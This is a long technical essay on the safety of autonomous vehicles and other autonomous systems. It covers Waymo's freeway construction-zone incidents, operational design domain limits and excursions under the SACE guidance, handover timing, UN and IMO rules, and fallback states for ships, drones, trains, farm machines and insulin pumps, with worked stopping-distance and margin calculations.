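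Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks in 2026 is better documented. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and that seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. One passenger told CBS News that his car had sped up despite the signs and flashing lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

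Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, a number given in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says a car might enter a construction zone at speed because it fails to recognise the zone or because it is "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second reason suggests that a car could have evidence of a closure and still give it too little weight, a fault that better detection would not fix.

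Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, but the fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company said the encounters on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries.

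That is also true of a near miss, and the people most at risk in a construction zone are workers on foot with their backs to traffic. The recurrence is more worrying than any single incident. Waymo had identified the problem, had months to work on it and issued a recall, but its cars still drove into a closed lane. The layout of roadworks varies from one night to the next, so a fix that handles the closures seen in April may not handle those in November.

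### The road authority or the vehicle

Manufacturers have mostly accepted that their vehicles have to cope with imperfect roads, instead of relying on somebody to keep the roads fit for the vehicles. Molloy and McDermid note that manufacturers generally want vehicles to be self-sufficient and not depend on equipment that would, for example, transmit the state of a traffic light. Waymo says it develops its driving system for "the world as it is, including when infrastructure fails".

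There are good reasons to put the burden on the company running the vehicle. The company chooses where to offer its service, while a rural highway authority did not choose to have a driverless minibus on its roads and may have no money to accommodate it. Human drivers cope with faded lines every day. A transmitter at a traffic light would lose power when the light did, unless it had a battery.

An authority also could not keep every line intact. Suppose paint wears through on 120 kilometres of a county's roads each year. About 120 kilometres are then bare at any time if crews repaint each gap after a year, but only about 10 if they repaint within a month. With the faster repairs, the minibus meets a bare stretch about a twelfth as often, but it still needs to manage the remaining 10 kilometres.

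The case for involving the road authority is strongest where it knows something the vehicle cannot find out in time. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes closures that the cars drove into as "pre-planned", so somebody knew the dates and locations in advance. A reliable public feed of closures could have kept the cars off those ramps, and would also have helped other companies and drivers with navigation apps. Good markings help human drivers too, so an authority that repaints a bend is doing more than subsidising a robotaxi firm.

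A feed can be wrong because crews start late, finish early or move the cones. A vehicle that relied on it would again be treating an absence, in this case a missing database entry, as proof that the road was open. The feed is therefore useful as a reason for extra caution, but a vehicle should never ignore a cone just because the feed lists no roadworks there.

In its filing, San Francisco asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult the city on those plans, rehearse them, and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. The city did not offer to make its traffic lights more reliable for robotaxis. Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its rule-making, since the company had already identified improvements.

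In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that after a failure like this, regulators should demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wanted federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff. The city and these critics have the better argument, because Waymo's improvements address the failure that has already happened, and the roadworks problem returned in November, which is a reason not to rely on a company's claim that a fix has worked.

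The vehicle has to remain responsible for responding safely, even if money and knowledge are shared, because no authority can guarantee lane markings, power and a phone signal at all times. The level crossing is the main exception on the minibus's route. When its warning lights fail, they look exactly as they do when no train is coming, and an approaching train may still be out of sight. The operator can have the minibus check with the signaller before each crossing, but only the railway can ensure that the barriers lower when the power fails.

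## Safety at and beyond the limits of the operational design domain

A missing lane line or a phone network outage can take the minibus outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its engineers designed it for, mid-trip. Its developer therefore has to support the claims that the minibus is safe within its ODD and that it stays safe when it leaves, as the SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues requires.

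Evidence that a system is safe inside its ODD does little to show that it is safe outside it. In the earlier livestock example, the minibus injured someone on only one trip in a million inside its ODD, but about 98% of the injuries happened outside it.

Osborne and Hawkins consider it "inevitable" that a system will sometimes leave its limits. Suppose the minibus's ODD has eight conditions, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a trip. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. At 20 trips a day, the minibus would leave its ODD about once every six days.

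The seventh stage of SACE covers excursions outside the operational design domain (ODD). The developer describes what lies outside the ODD, makes sure the system can recognise the boundary, checks the transitions across it, chooses a strategy that keeps the risk low, and shows that the system follows that strategy.

### What lies outside

Hawkins and colleagues suggest a table that sets conditions inside the limits beside those outside. For the minibus, it might begin like this.

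| Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD | What changes for the minibus |
|---|---|---|
| Rain below 2.5 mm an hour | Cloudburst | It needs further to stop, and spray hides the verge |
| No fog | Fog on the farm road | It detects a cow at 50 metres instead of 150 |
| Marked rural roads | Diversion down an unmarked lane | It has no line to follow and little room to pass a tractor |
| Working mobile connection | No signal | It cannot reach a remote assistant |

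The diversion resembles an example in the guidance, in which a car can drive itself only on motorways, but an accident closes lanes and traffic has to move onto a minor road. The car has to recognise the minor road as the edge of its ODD, even though every vehicle around it is going that way.

The table also helps show whether a standard response would still work. If a drone loses contact with its base, landing may be a good response over a field. But if a storm has blown the drone out to sea, it has to detect that it is over water before it starts to land. The minibus likewise needs sensors that work well enough in fog to find a stopping place, even if its engineers never meant it to carry passengers in fog.

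### Recognising the boundary

Shakeri notes that a vehicle has to monitor whether it is inside its ODD in order to decide when to start a minimal risk manoeuvre or ask a person to take over. But the software has only measurements of the surrounding conditions, and those measurements may be late or wrong.

Late recognition is the more obvious danger. If the minibus enters a fog bank at 60 mph, it travels 80 metres in the three seconds its software takes to recognise the fog. With 50 metres of visibility, it could hit a stopped car that was out of sight when the minibus entered the fog.

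Early recognition can also be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that navigates by itself only where the channel is wide enough. If it gives up control too soon, while the channel is still wide, the crew may not be ready to take over. A route through wider channels would reduce the number of handovers.

False alarms are hard to eliminate without delaying the detection of real hazards. Suppose the minibus checks for fog ten times a second and wrongly reports it once in a million checks. It would then raise a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. If the software waits for ten reports in a row, isolated errors almost never cause false alarms, but it detects real fog 0.9 seconds later, or 24 metres further on at 60 mph.

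Some conditions have no sensor of their own, so engineers measure something related as a proxy. In one of SACE's examples, a car's ODD sets a maximum rainfall, and the car treats the switch to rapid windscreen wiping as a sign that it has reached the limit. Hawkins and colleagues consider this acceptable because the wipers speed up at a rainfall below the limit.

The proxy is safe only while that remains true. Spray from a lorry could set off the rapid wipers on a dry day, which would be a nuisance. A software update that made the wipers less sensitive for the passengers' comfort would be more serious, because the car might then keep driving in rain above its limit. The engineers responsible for the wipers would need to know that their setting had become part of the safety case.

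A margin allows for delay and measurement error by making the system act before it reaches the true limit. For example, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might use 12 km/h as its limit. If a condition worsens at a rate *r*, the system takes a time *t*₁ to notice and *t*₂ to respond, and the sensor may be wrong by *e*, the margin should be at least

*r*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *e*.

Suppose rainfall can increase by 0.2 mm an hour each minute. If the minibus needs one minute to measure the change and three to reach a stopping place, and its sensor may be wrong by 0.3 mm an hour, the margin is 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 = 1.1 mm an hour. The minibus should therefore begin its response at 1.4 mm an hour instead of 2.5. This rules out service in much of the light rain the vehicle was designed for. A faster sensor or more stopping places would allow service in more of that rain.

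Conditions near a limit can also make a system switch rapidly in and out of normal service. If successive readings are 1.3, 1.5, 1.3, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.5, a single threshold of 1.4 produces five changes of state. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and resuming normal service. If the minibus leaves normal service above 1.4 but may resume it only below 1.0, the same readings produce one change. If the gap between the thresholds is too wide, the minibus will still be waiting in a lay-by long after the shower has passed.

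Hawkins and colleagues want developers to check four situations: approaching the ODD boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system may recognize the situation too early, too late, falsely, not at all, or for too short or too long a time. Developers therefore have 24 cases to check for a single limit. If an ODD has several interacting limits, they need simulation and analysis as well as tests, because tests can only sample its boundary.

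### Rain, sleet and snow

Better sensors cannot fix a vaguely defined limit. In another of SACE's examples, a farm robot can work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls during heavy rain, the rain turns to sleet and then to snow. The robot cannot tell when it has left its ODD, and two engineers who knew the exact state of the precipitation might also disagree about when it did.

A developer could replace the word "snow" with a measurable condition, such as any rain or snow below 3°C. The robot could check that easily, but it would stop in some cold rain that it could have handled.

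It may be better to base the limit on the designers' reason for excluding snow. If they were worried about grip, the limit should refer to grip, but if flakes confuse the laser sensor, it should refer to the distance at which the robot can detect a person. The two problems may begin at different times, since wet flakes could shorten the detection distance well before any snow settled on the ground.

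Limits of this kind also cover causes that nobody listed. Smoke, dust and a dirty lens shorten the detection distance, and wet leaves reduce grip. But a vehicle may not detect how slippery a surface is until its wheels begin to slide, so air temperature is still a useful early warning.

### Four states and the transitions between them

Hawkins and colleagues classify a system by whether it is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its limits, which gives four states for the minibus.

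| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Driving itself | Normal service in light rain | Still driving after snow has begun |
| Under human control | A technician moves it round the depot on a dry day | A technician drives it home through snow |

A vehicle under human control should never start driving itself outside its ODD, whether it was inside or outside the ODD a moment earlier. The guidance treats both transitions as system errors. Developers could guard against them by preventing autonomous driving from starting until the software has confirmed every ODD condition, treating any unknown condition as unmet.

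Driving autonomously outside the ODD increases the risk, and the vehicle should not do it for long, but nobody can rule it out. Hawkins and colleagues accept that continuing autonomously may even be "the safest option" if nobody is available to take over. A minibus with no driver will often have nobody available.

The guidance gives a more optimistic assessment of a person taking control when the system is already outside its limits, saying this "should be safe". For handovers that begin inside the limits, it adds the condition that they succeed in time. That condition matters at least as much outside the limits, where the person may be taking over in a snowstorm.

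The four states also don't cover a driverless minibus that has stopped in a lay-by and is waiting for help. It is no longer driving itself, but nobody else is controlling it. Hawkins and colleagues offer the model as a generic one for developers to adapt, and a fifth state would be useful for this vehicle.

A rule that an automated vehicle must never start moving outside its operational design domain (ODD) may need an exception. Suppose a minibus's ODD excludes snow, and its computer restarts on a level crossing just as snow begins. The rule would leave the passengers on the tracks. The developer could permit only a slow move to the nearest clear space beyond the tracks, and test it in snow. The rule would then depend on the minibus's location as well as the weather.

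### Choosing a response

SACE's "minimum risk strategy" is broader than the minimal risk condition because it can include continuing to drive. Often the safest response is to return to the ODD. A submersible that has sunk too deep can do this by rising, but a car cannot change the weather that has taken it outside its ODD. A strategy may also be a set of behaviours, like the safe mode in which a satellite turns its solar panels to the sun and listens for commands.

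The people who choose the strategy usually don't bear the risk. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers decide what is acceptable for a car, while its occupants and other road users may be harmed. They want developers to document and communicate the basis for that decision. On the minibus's route, continuing slowly in fog would affect the farmer as well as the passengers.

One possible response is to continue operating within a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions that applies after a fault or a change in the environment. Colwell and colleagues considered this idea only for faults in the vehicle. Osborne and Hawkins extended it to changes in the environment and to combinations of the two.

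Speed is the simplest condition to reduce. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during its reaction time *t*, and then *v*²/2*a* while braking at a rate *a*. To stop for a stationary object that comes into view at a distance *D*, it needs

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *D*.

The highest permissible speed is therefore

*v* = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*D*/*a*) − *t*).

Suppose fog cuts visibility to 50 metres and the minibus takes 0.5 seconds to react. It can stop within the distance it can see at speeds up to 72 km/h on a dry road, where it can brake at 5 m/s², but only up to about 53 km/h on a slippery road, where it can brake at 2.5 m/s².

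The calculation also applies to faults. In one of SACE's examples, a passenger shuttle's long-range sensors fail, and it continues at low speed on its short-range sensors to take its passengers somewhere safe. If those sensors can detect obstacles only 20 metres ahead, the limits are as follows.

| Detection distance | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 72 km/h | 53 km/h |
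| 20 metres | 43 km/h | 32 km/h |

A developer who considered each problem separately would allow 53 km/h on the slippery road and 43 km/h after the sensor fault. If both problems occurred together, even 43 km/h would be too fast. This is a good reason to include combinations of problems, as Osborne and Hawkins propose.

Limits set separately can be unsafe because conditions interact. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical vehicle that may drive through fog in daytime if visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 mph. Assuming dry-road braking and the same reaction time at both speeds, the vehicle would need about 85 metres to stop from just under 60 mph. If its sensors could detect obstacles only within 10 metres, its speed limit should be about 17 mph. These numbers are illustrative, and radar might detect obstacles beyond the visible distance, but a real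 ODD should link the speed limit to the visibility limit.

The formula gives only a maximum speed. It assumes that the object ahead is not moving towards the minibus, which would be wrong for an oncoming tractor on a narrow lane. It also leaves out traffic behind. On the motorway, a minibus doing 53 km/h in fog might stop in time for a broken-down car and still be hit from behind by a lorry. The minibus would be safer leaving at the next exit, or not joining the motorway at all.

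### Three ways through emergency roadworks

Hawkins and colleagues describe three strategies for an automated car that reaches emergency roadworks on a highway:

1. The car continues to do all the driving, but at a lower maximum speed.
2. It continues at up to normal speed but only keeps itself in its lane, and the driver takes over everything else.
3. It slows down and also limits itself to lane keeping.

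The second and third strategies need a driver, so the minibus can use only the first. Those two also retain the function that roadworks are most likely to disrupt, since old and new lane lines often conflict there.

A lower speed gives the vehicle more time to react and makes any collision less severe. It does not help the vehicle recognise that a lane is closed, and failure to recognise closed lanes seems to have been part of Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones. The first strategy is therefore adequate only if the minibus can still identify the permitted path. Otherwise it has to stop before the cones or take another route.

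### Handing control to a person

A handover takes longer than a driver's first reaction. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. At 60 mph, a car travels about 940 metres in that time.

A single figure for the delay cannot show how much slower some drivers are, or how much the delay depends on what they were doing. Designers need to know both, because an allowance that suits the typical driver may be too short for many others.

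If the ODD ends at a motorway exit, the car can find the exit on a map and begin the handover a kilometre or two early. A flash flood can put the car outside its ODD without warning, and the car then has to keep driving safely during the handover or slow to a stop. A Level 3 system therefore needs some ability to handle conditions outside its ODD, even though a person is there to take over.

The guidance raises several other difficulties:

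- People are bad at watching a system that rarely needs them, and may miss the moment to intervene.
- They lose skill through lack of practice, although handovers tend to come in difficult conditions.
- They may misunderstand a safe manoeuvre and override it.
- The person and the system may each be unsure which of them is in control.

Standby drivers on the minibus route would get little practice at taking over. If a driver had to take over on one trip in 2,000, a service with 20 trips a day would need a handover every 100 days, and each of five drivers would do one about every 500 days. Regular simulator practice would help, but the operator would have to pay for it on top of the drivers' wages.

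Remote assistance avoids some of these problems because the assistant does not have to steer. But the minibus still drives itself, so if an assistant looks at a snowy road and tells it to proceed, the minibus is operating autonomously outside its ODD. The assistant's advice may correct a mistake about what is on the road, but it cannot improve the tyres' grip or restore a failed sensor. A remote driver who controlled the vehicle would end its autonomous operation, but would need a reliable connection and a good view of the surroundings.

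The minibus's ODD requires a working mobile connection, so it cannot count on remote help if it has left the ODD by losing that connection. Even with a good connection, a reply that takes a minute is too late for a vehicle moving at 30 mph, which travels 800 metres in that time. The minibus must therefore reach a place where it can wait for help. Many vehicles may be waiting at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

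### What the UN rules require

Regulation 185, the UN's pending regulation on automated driving, covers buses and cars, according to the vehicle categories listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If a handover fails because the user is not sufficiently engaged in time, the vehicle must fall back to a stop.

The UN texts call this fallback a "mitigated risk condition", a more accurate name than "minimal risk condition". A May 2026 proposal to amend the parallel global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets its deceleration at 4 m/s². At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 60 mph stops in 6.7 seconds and about 90 metres, well before a driver who needs 35 seconds to regain steady control has done so.

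In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes for when the user chooses to switch the system off. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one class of system would begin the procedure only if it could determine that the user was available to take over. If the user was not sufficiently engaged when the time ran out, the system could resume driving instead of stopping, and would have to explain why.

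This makes sense while the vehicle is inside its ODD, because stopping would create a needless new risk. It would be a mistake at the edge of the ODD, where resuming could mean driving into the flood that prompted the handover. The proposal avoids this mistake as long as it applies only when the user starts the handover and the vehicle checks that its conditions still hold.

The main requirement for the driverless minibus is the fallback, much as Britain's draft principle 9 calls for a strategy when a vehicle is about to leave its limits. The UN rules also require continuous performance monitoring and the recording of safety-relevant data, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If manufacturers recorded each time a vehicle left its operational design domain, regulators could compare how often vehicles did so with how often they recognised that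 they had.

### Conditions nobody described

After choosing a strategy, the developer has to show that the system carries it out. One objection is that nobody can prove a vehicle safe in conditions that nobody has described. Hawkins and colleagues partly agree. They do not expect the description of conditions outside the operational design domain to be exhaustive, and they say that people can analyse only what they can imagine.

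The developer should have to show that the minibus will respond safely for a limited time, until it is back inside its ODD or has stopped somewhere suitable, but not that it can drive in every condition outside the ODD. There may be endless reasons to stop, but the minibus has only a few possible responses. If it has four responses and engineers divide the route into 60 stretches, they have 240 combinations to examine.

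Some conditions, such as ice, would also weaken the response itself by making the brakes less effective. The engineers could therefore repeat the analysis with every combination of half the usual braking, half the detection distance and no phone connection, without specifying what caused each loss. There are eight combinations, including the one with none of these problems, so the 240 cases become 1,920, which is still manageable in simulation.

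This answer works much less well for recognition. A safe stop is useless if the minibus does not detect that it should stop, and engineers cannot deliberately test a condition they have not thought of. Monitoring grip and detection distance would catch many unfamiliar conditions, but it would not reveal that the software was failing to detect a worker because of his yellow clothing while every sensor appeared to work normally.

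The operator can still gather some evidence during the year with a human driver at the wheel. If the minibus leaves its ODD about every six days, it will do so about 58 times that year. If the minibus recognises all 58 excursions, the operator can be 95% confident that its true recognition rate is at least 95%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would require about 300 excursions without a miss, which would take one minibus about five years or a fleet of 20 about three months.

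These figures assume that the driver notices every excursion and that future excursions resemble those in the record. Even then, a recognition rate of 95% would leave about three unrecognised excursions a year. These might do no harm in the village car park, but one at the level crossing could be fatal, so the operator would need stronger evidence there before removing the driver.

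## Safe on water, in the air, on rails, on farms and in hospitals

The minibus can usually end a trip by stopping if something goes wrong, so its designers mainly have to decide where it should stop. Other autonomous systems may not be able to stop safely. A ship without power drifts, and a drone without power falls. An infusion pump is easy to stop, but the patient may need the drug.

### Ships

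A ship has no brakes, so it stops slowly and can drift once it has stopped. A cargo ship that is travelling at 12 knots, or 6.2 metres a second, and can slow by 0.01 metres a second every second needs about 1.9 kilometres and ten minutes to stop. If wind and current then push it sideways at half a metre a second, and it has 60 metres of clear water on each side, it will reach the edge of the channel in two minutes. An anchor may hold it if the water is shallow enough and the seabed is firm, but a ship anchored in a busy channel obstructs other vessels.

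In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. It applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) confirms that the code is not mandatory. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

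The text of the code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), uses the term "fallback state" rather than the road term "minimal risk condition". A ship should enter this state, which its designers define in advance, when it cannot stay within its operational envelope, the description of its capabilities and limitations. The definition does not mention stopping, and depending on the ship, the state might be lying at anchor, holding position with the engines or continuing slowly on a clear heading. The ship therefore needs enough electrical power to maintain the state, machinery that tolerates a lost data link, and an anchor that works without anyone on deck.

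The code is stricter than SAE's road definition, which requires only that a stop reduce the risk of a crash. A fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, and the ship should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment while it recovers. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need several independent fallback states available at any time. By this standard, a minibus stranded on a level crossing would not be in an acceptable fallback state, even if its software had performed well.

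Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that navigates by itself only in wide channels. On a seaway of varying width, it may have to hand control to its crew and take it back repeatedly. It could hand over control too soon or keep it after the channel has become too narrow. If the crew need ten minutes to prepare, a ship doing 12 knots must warn them 3.7 kilometres before the channel narrows. If the narrow stretches are closer together than that, the crew would have no time to stand down between them and might as well stay in control throughout.

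At sea, another vessel may not be sending an identification signal. International rules require the automatic identification system on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on other voyages, and passenger ships of any size. A small fishing boat need not carry it, so an autonomous ship that assumed the water was clear when it received no signal could hit one.

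Avoiding an unexpected hazard may not be enough if it is a life raft in the ship's path, because the master may have a legal duty to help the people in it. Under the IMO code, each ship should have a rescue plan, rescue equipment that works without a crew, and a place where survivors can stay and talk to the control centre ashore. The road standards include no comparable duty to rescue strangers.

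### Drones

A drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a drone being blown out to sea. The storm is the unexpected hazard, and the lost data link is the missing expected feature. Landing may then no longer be the right response.

Whether the drone should turn back depends on the wind and the battery. If it flies at 15 metres a second through the air, against a wind of 10 metres a second from the land, it approaches the shore at only 5 metres a second. With eight minutes of power, it can return from at most 2.4 kilometres out, compared with 7.2 kilometres in still air. If it is already 3 kilometres out, turning back would end in an uncontrolled fall 600 metres from the beach, perhaps among boats. It might be better to descend at once, while the drone can still steer to an empty patch of water.

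Pek and Althoff's test of whether a vehicle can always reach another safe state partly applies to the drone. The designers would have to include the remaining battery charge in the drone's state. But the method starts from a state in which the vehicle can stand still indefinitely, and a drone in the air has no such state.

The definition of harm also affects where a drone should come down. Nobody is on board, so if only injuries to people count, empty water is one of the safest places and a crowded beach is one of the worst. If damage to property and the environment counts too, the designers have to consider the lost drone and its sunken battery.

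European Union rules require a risk assessment for many drone flights outside the lowest-risk category. Operators often use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which considers the risk to people on the ground and in other aircraft. The operator plans a flight area, a margin in which the drone can respond to a problem, and a buffer on the ground in case it crashes outside both.

In a simple version of the rule, the buffer is at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses lift at 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds to fall. At 15 metres a second it would travel 68 metres forwards and land inside a 100-metre buffer, but at 25 metres a second it would travel 113 metres and land outside it. A faster drone therefore needs a wider buffer. The assessment also depends on where people are during the flight, since a crowd could gather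 on a landing site that was empty when the operator planned it.

A satellite cannot stop either, and may lose contact with the ground for long periods, for example during eclipses. Because nobody is nearby, its safe mode mainly has to protect the satellite itself. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an underwater robot in a similar mode must also avoid endangering people and other vessels. The safest response for a drone over a town might even be one that destroys the drone.

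### Trains

Stopping is the traditional safe state on a railway because signalling keeps other trains away from a stopped train. But stopping can be wrong when a train is on fire in a tunnel, where smoke collects and passengers may have a long walk to an exit. European Union technical rules therefore require passenger trains to be able to keep running with a fire on board until they reach a suitable place to fight it. A train travelling at 80 km/h would take three minutes to reach such a place 4 kilometres away. An autonomous train that braked for every fire alarm would defeat the purpose of this rule.

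Outside tunnels, the main difficulty is stopping in time. Suppose a train and the minibus are both travelling at 60 km/h and each takes half a second to react. If the train brakes at 1.2 m/s² and the minibus at 5 m/s², the train needs about 124 metres to stop and the minibus 36. The train also can't steer around obstacles.

In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) propose a method called SACRED for this kind of problem. Their case study is a proposed light-rail system in Berlin that would run without onboard staff and detect obstacles with front-mounted cameras. They also warn against relying on average performance. For example, a detector that finds 99.9% of obstacles could still miss every person lying between the rails.

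The method has seven steps:

1. Turn the idea into a description of where the train will run and a critical scenario to study.
2. Identify hazards from that description and from the experience of earlier systems.
3. Check the hazards against incident reports or interviews with drivers, and work out the best responses.
4. Rank the hazards again. If new ones have emerged, revise the description and repeat steps 2 and 3.
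5. Plan how to manage the most serious hazards, including those the system fails to detect.
6. Compare the proposed design with existing technology.
7. Define the conditions and limits within which the train can operate safely.

In the second step, engineers classify each hazard as "physical" or "digital". A person on the track is a physical hazard. If the software fails to distinguish her dark coat from the shadow of a bridge, that error is a digital hazard. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ, since a fence may keep her off the track but will not correct the software.

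The third step is the most relevant to removing the driver, because it records some of what drivers do without written instructions. For example, a driver might notice a missing fence panel beside the line, slow down and report it, while a detector that detects only objects on the track would miss it. An interview could reveal this before anyone is on the track.

SACRED is still a plan for finding hazards and does not show that a driverless train can avoid them. Testing was limited because the Berlin system was hypothetical when Hunter and colleagues wrote. They left the details of the steps and of the physical–digital split to later work.

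### Farm machines

A field has little traffic, and the farmer has some control over who enters. But a crop can hide whatever is in it. A fawn in long grass may lie still as a mower approaches, and a walker may be sitting out of sight.

Suppose a driverless mower can detect a fawn only 2 metres ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s². The formula used to set the minibus's speed limit in fog would limit the mower to about 8 km/h. At 12 km/h it would need 3.5 metres to stop. Searching the field with a heat-sensing camera before mowing could help more than driving slowly, especially if the grass hides the fawn until the mower reaches it.

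For a mower, "stopped" has to include the blades. If the wheels stop but the blades spin for another five seconds, the machine is still dangerous to anything within reach. Where it stops can matter too, because a hot engine on dry straw may start a fire. Otherwise, waiting does little harm, since a machine in the middle of a field rarely blocks anyone. The farm robot that cannot tell when rain has turned to snow can therefore stop early without creating a new danger.

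A stationary machine can also fall over. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous excavator on a construction site that must never exceed its maximum tilt, because uneven ground or resistance to its bucket could topple it. Similarly, a farm loader with wheels 2 metres apart and a centre of gravity 1 metre high tips sideways on a 45-degree slope. If a raised load lifts the centre of gravity to 1.6 metres, the loader tips at 32 degrees. A safe stop may therefore include lowering the load.

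The 2024 edition of ISO 18497, the international safety standard for autonomous farm machinery, has separate parts on obstacle protection and on autonomous operating zones. A farmer who can keep people out of a zone relies less on the machine to detect them. But the zone depends on features such as a closed gate, and if somebody leaves it open, obstacle detection may be the only protection left. In a field with a public footpath, the farmer cannot exclude people, so the machine must detect them reliably.

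### Infusion pumps

An autonomous insulin pump in an intensive care unit can stop at once without blocking anyone, but the patient's blood sugar may then rise dangerously. The pump described by Hawkins and colleagues can increase, decrease, maintain or stop the infusion, and any of these may be wrong. For example, reducing insulin during a spike in blood sugar could be fatal if the patient has other illnesses or no clinician notices.

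The missing expected feature in this case is the connection to the hospital's electronic patient records. When it fails, the pump may have to keep its current rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts, because the records may contain something the pump cannot measure. For example, a doctor might have just prescribed a steroid, which can raise blood sugar, or a nurse might have stopped the patient's feed. The steroid is an unexpected hazard if the designers assumed that the pump would always receive this information.

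However, the same guidance lists a pump that maintains its rate while blood sugar rises as a hazardous scenario. Keeping the rate constant is therefore safe only for a limited time. If blood sugar is *g*, its dangerous limit is *L* and it is moving towards that limit at a rate *r*, the time available is

*T* = |*L* − *g*| / *r*.

Suppose the designers set the limits at 4 and 14 millimoles per litre. A patient at 8 whose level is rising by 3 an hour will reach the upper limit in two hours, and a patient at 6 whose level is falling by 2 an hour will reach the lower limit in one. Stopping the insulin would probably be safer for the second patient than maintaining it, and the pump's sensor may already show the fall. A better fallback might allow the pump to reduce or stop the infusion when blood sugar is dangerously low, but never increase it. Doctors would have to judge whether the sensor is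 reliable enough for that.

Such a fallback also relies on somebody responding. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a safety requirement that alarms should not unnecessarily distract nurses from other tasks. If a network failure disconnects 12 pumps at once and one nurse needs five minutes for each, the last patient waits 55 minutes, which is almost all the time available to the patient whose blood sugar is falling. The pumps should therefore rank their alarms by the time remaining, so that the nurse attends to that patient first.

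### What carries over from the road

| System | Can it stop? | Is stopping safe? | Who else is at risk? | How closed is the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minibus | Yes, within tens of metres | In a parking bay, but not on a level crossing | Other road users, train passengers | Open |
| Ship | Slowly, and it then drifts | Only if it can hold its position in a suitable place | Other crews, people ashore, marine life | Mostly open, with some controlled channels |
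| Drone | It can hover until the battery runs down | Only after landing in a suitable place | People below and in other aircraft | Open, though operators can restrict the area |
| Train | Yes, but over a long distance | Usually, but not when on fire in a tunnel | People on the track, other trains | Mostly closed by fences and signals |
| Farm machine | Yes, if its tools stop too | Usually, on firm and fairly level ground | Workers, walkers, animals | Partly closed by fences and gates |
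| Insulin pump | Immediately | Often not, because the patient may need the drug | Other patients, if alarms occupy the nurses | An enclosed ward, but a changing patient |

The minimal risk condition applies in these settings if it means a planned state with less risk, but the requirement that the machine be stopped does not. The IMO's fallback state suits more kinds of machine because designers can define it as an anchorage, a heading or an infusion rate. They still have to justify how long the machine can remain in that state.

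The concept of a reduced operating domain also applies beyond road vehicles. Hawkins and colleagues use the term both for the road shuttle that slows down after losing its long-range sensors and for the insulin pump that is not allowed to change its rate.

Operational design domains (ODDs) are useful in every sector, but they can have gaps as well as outer limits. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of software that looks for tumours in medical images, whose developers have enough training data only for patients aged 40–45 and 65–85. A 55-year-old is outside the ODD, despite being between the youngest and oldest patients the software can handle, so the safe response is to leave the image to a radiologist.

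"Operational design domain" (ODD) also has a different meaning at sea. The IMO code applies it to an individual system or function and uses "operational envelope" for the whole ship. If fog takes a camera system outside its ODD but the ship can still navigate safely by radar, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may continue. The code's ODD also includes internal events such as component failures, whereas SAE's describes operating conditions. An engineer who moves from cars to ships could therefore misread a report that a system has left its ODD.

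The ISO road standards count only harm to people, which is too narrow for an oil tanker. The IMO defines hazards as threats to human life, health, property or the environment, which is closer to UL 4600's "loss". The comparison with human operation still applies to ships, since the IMO wants autonomous ships to be as safe as conventional ships are expected to be. An equivalent test for the pump would compare it with the care a nurse would otherwise give, including delays on a busy ward.

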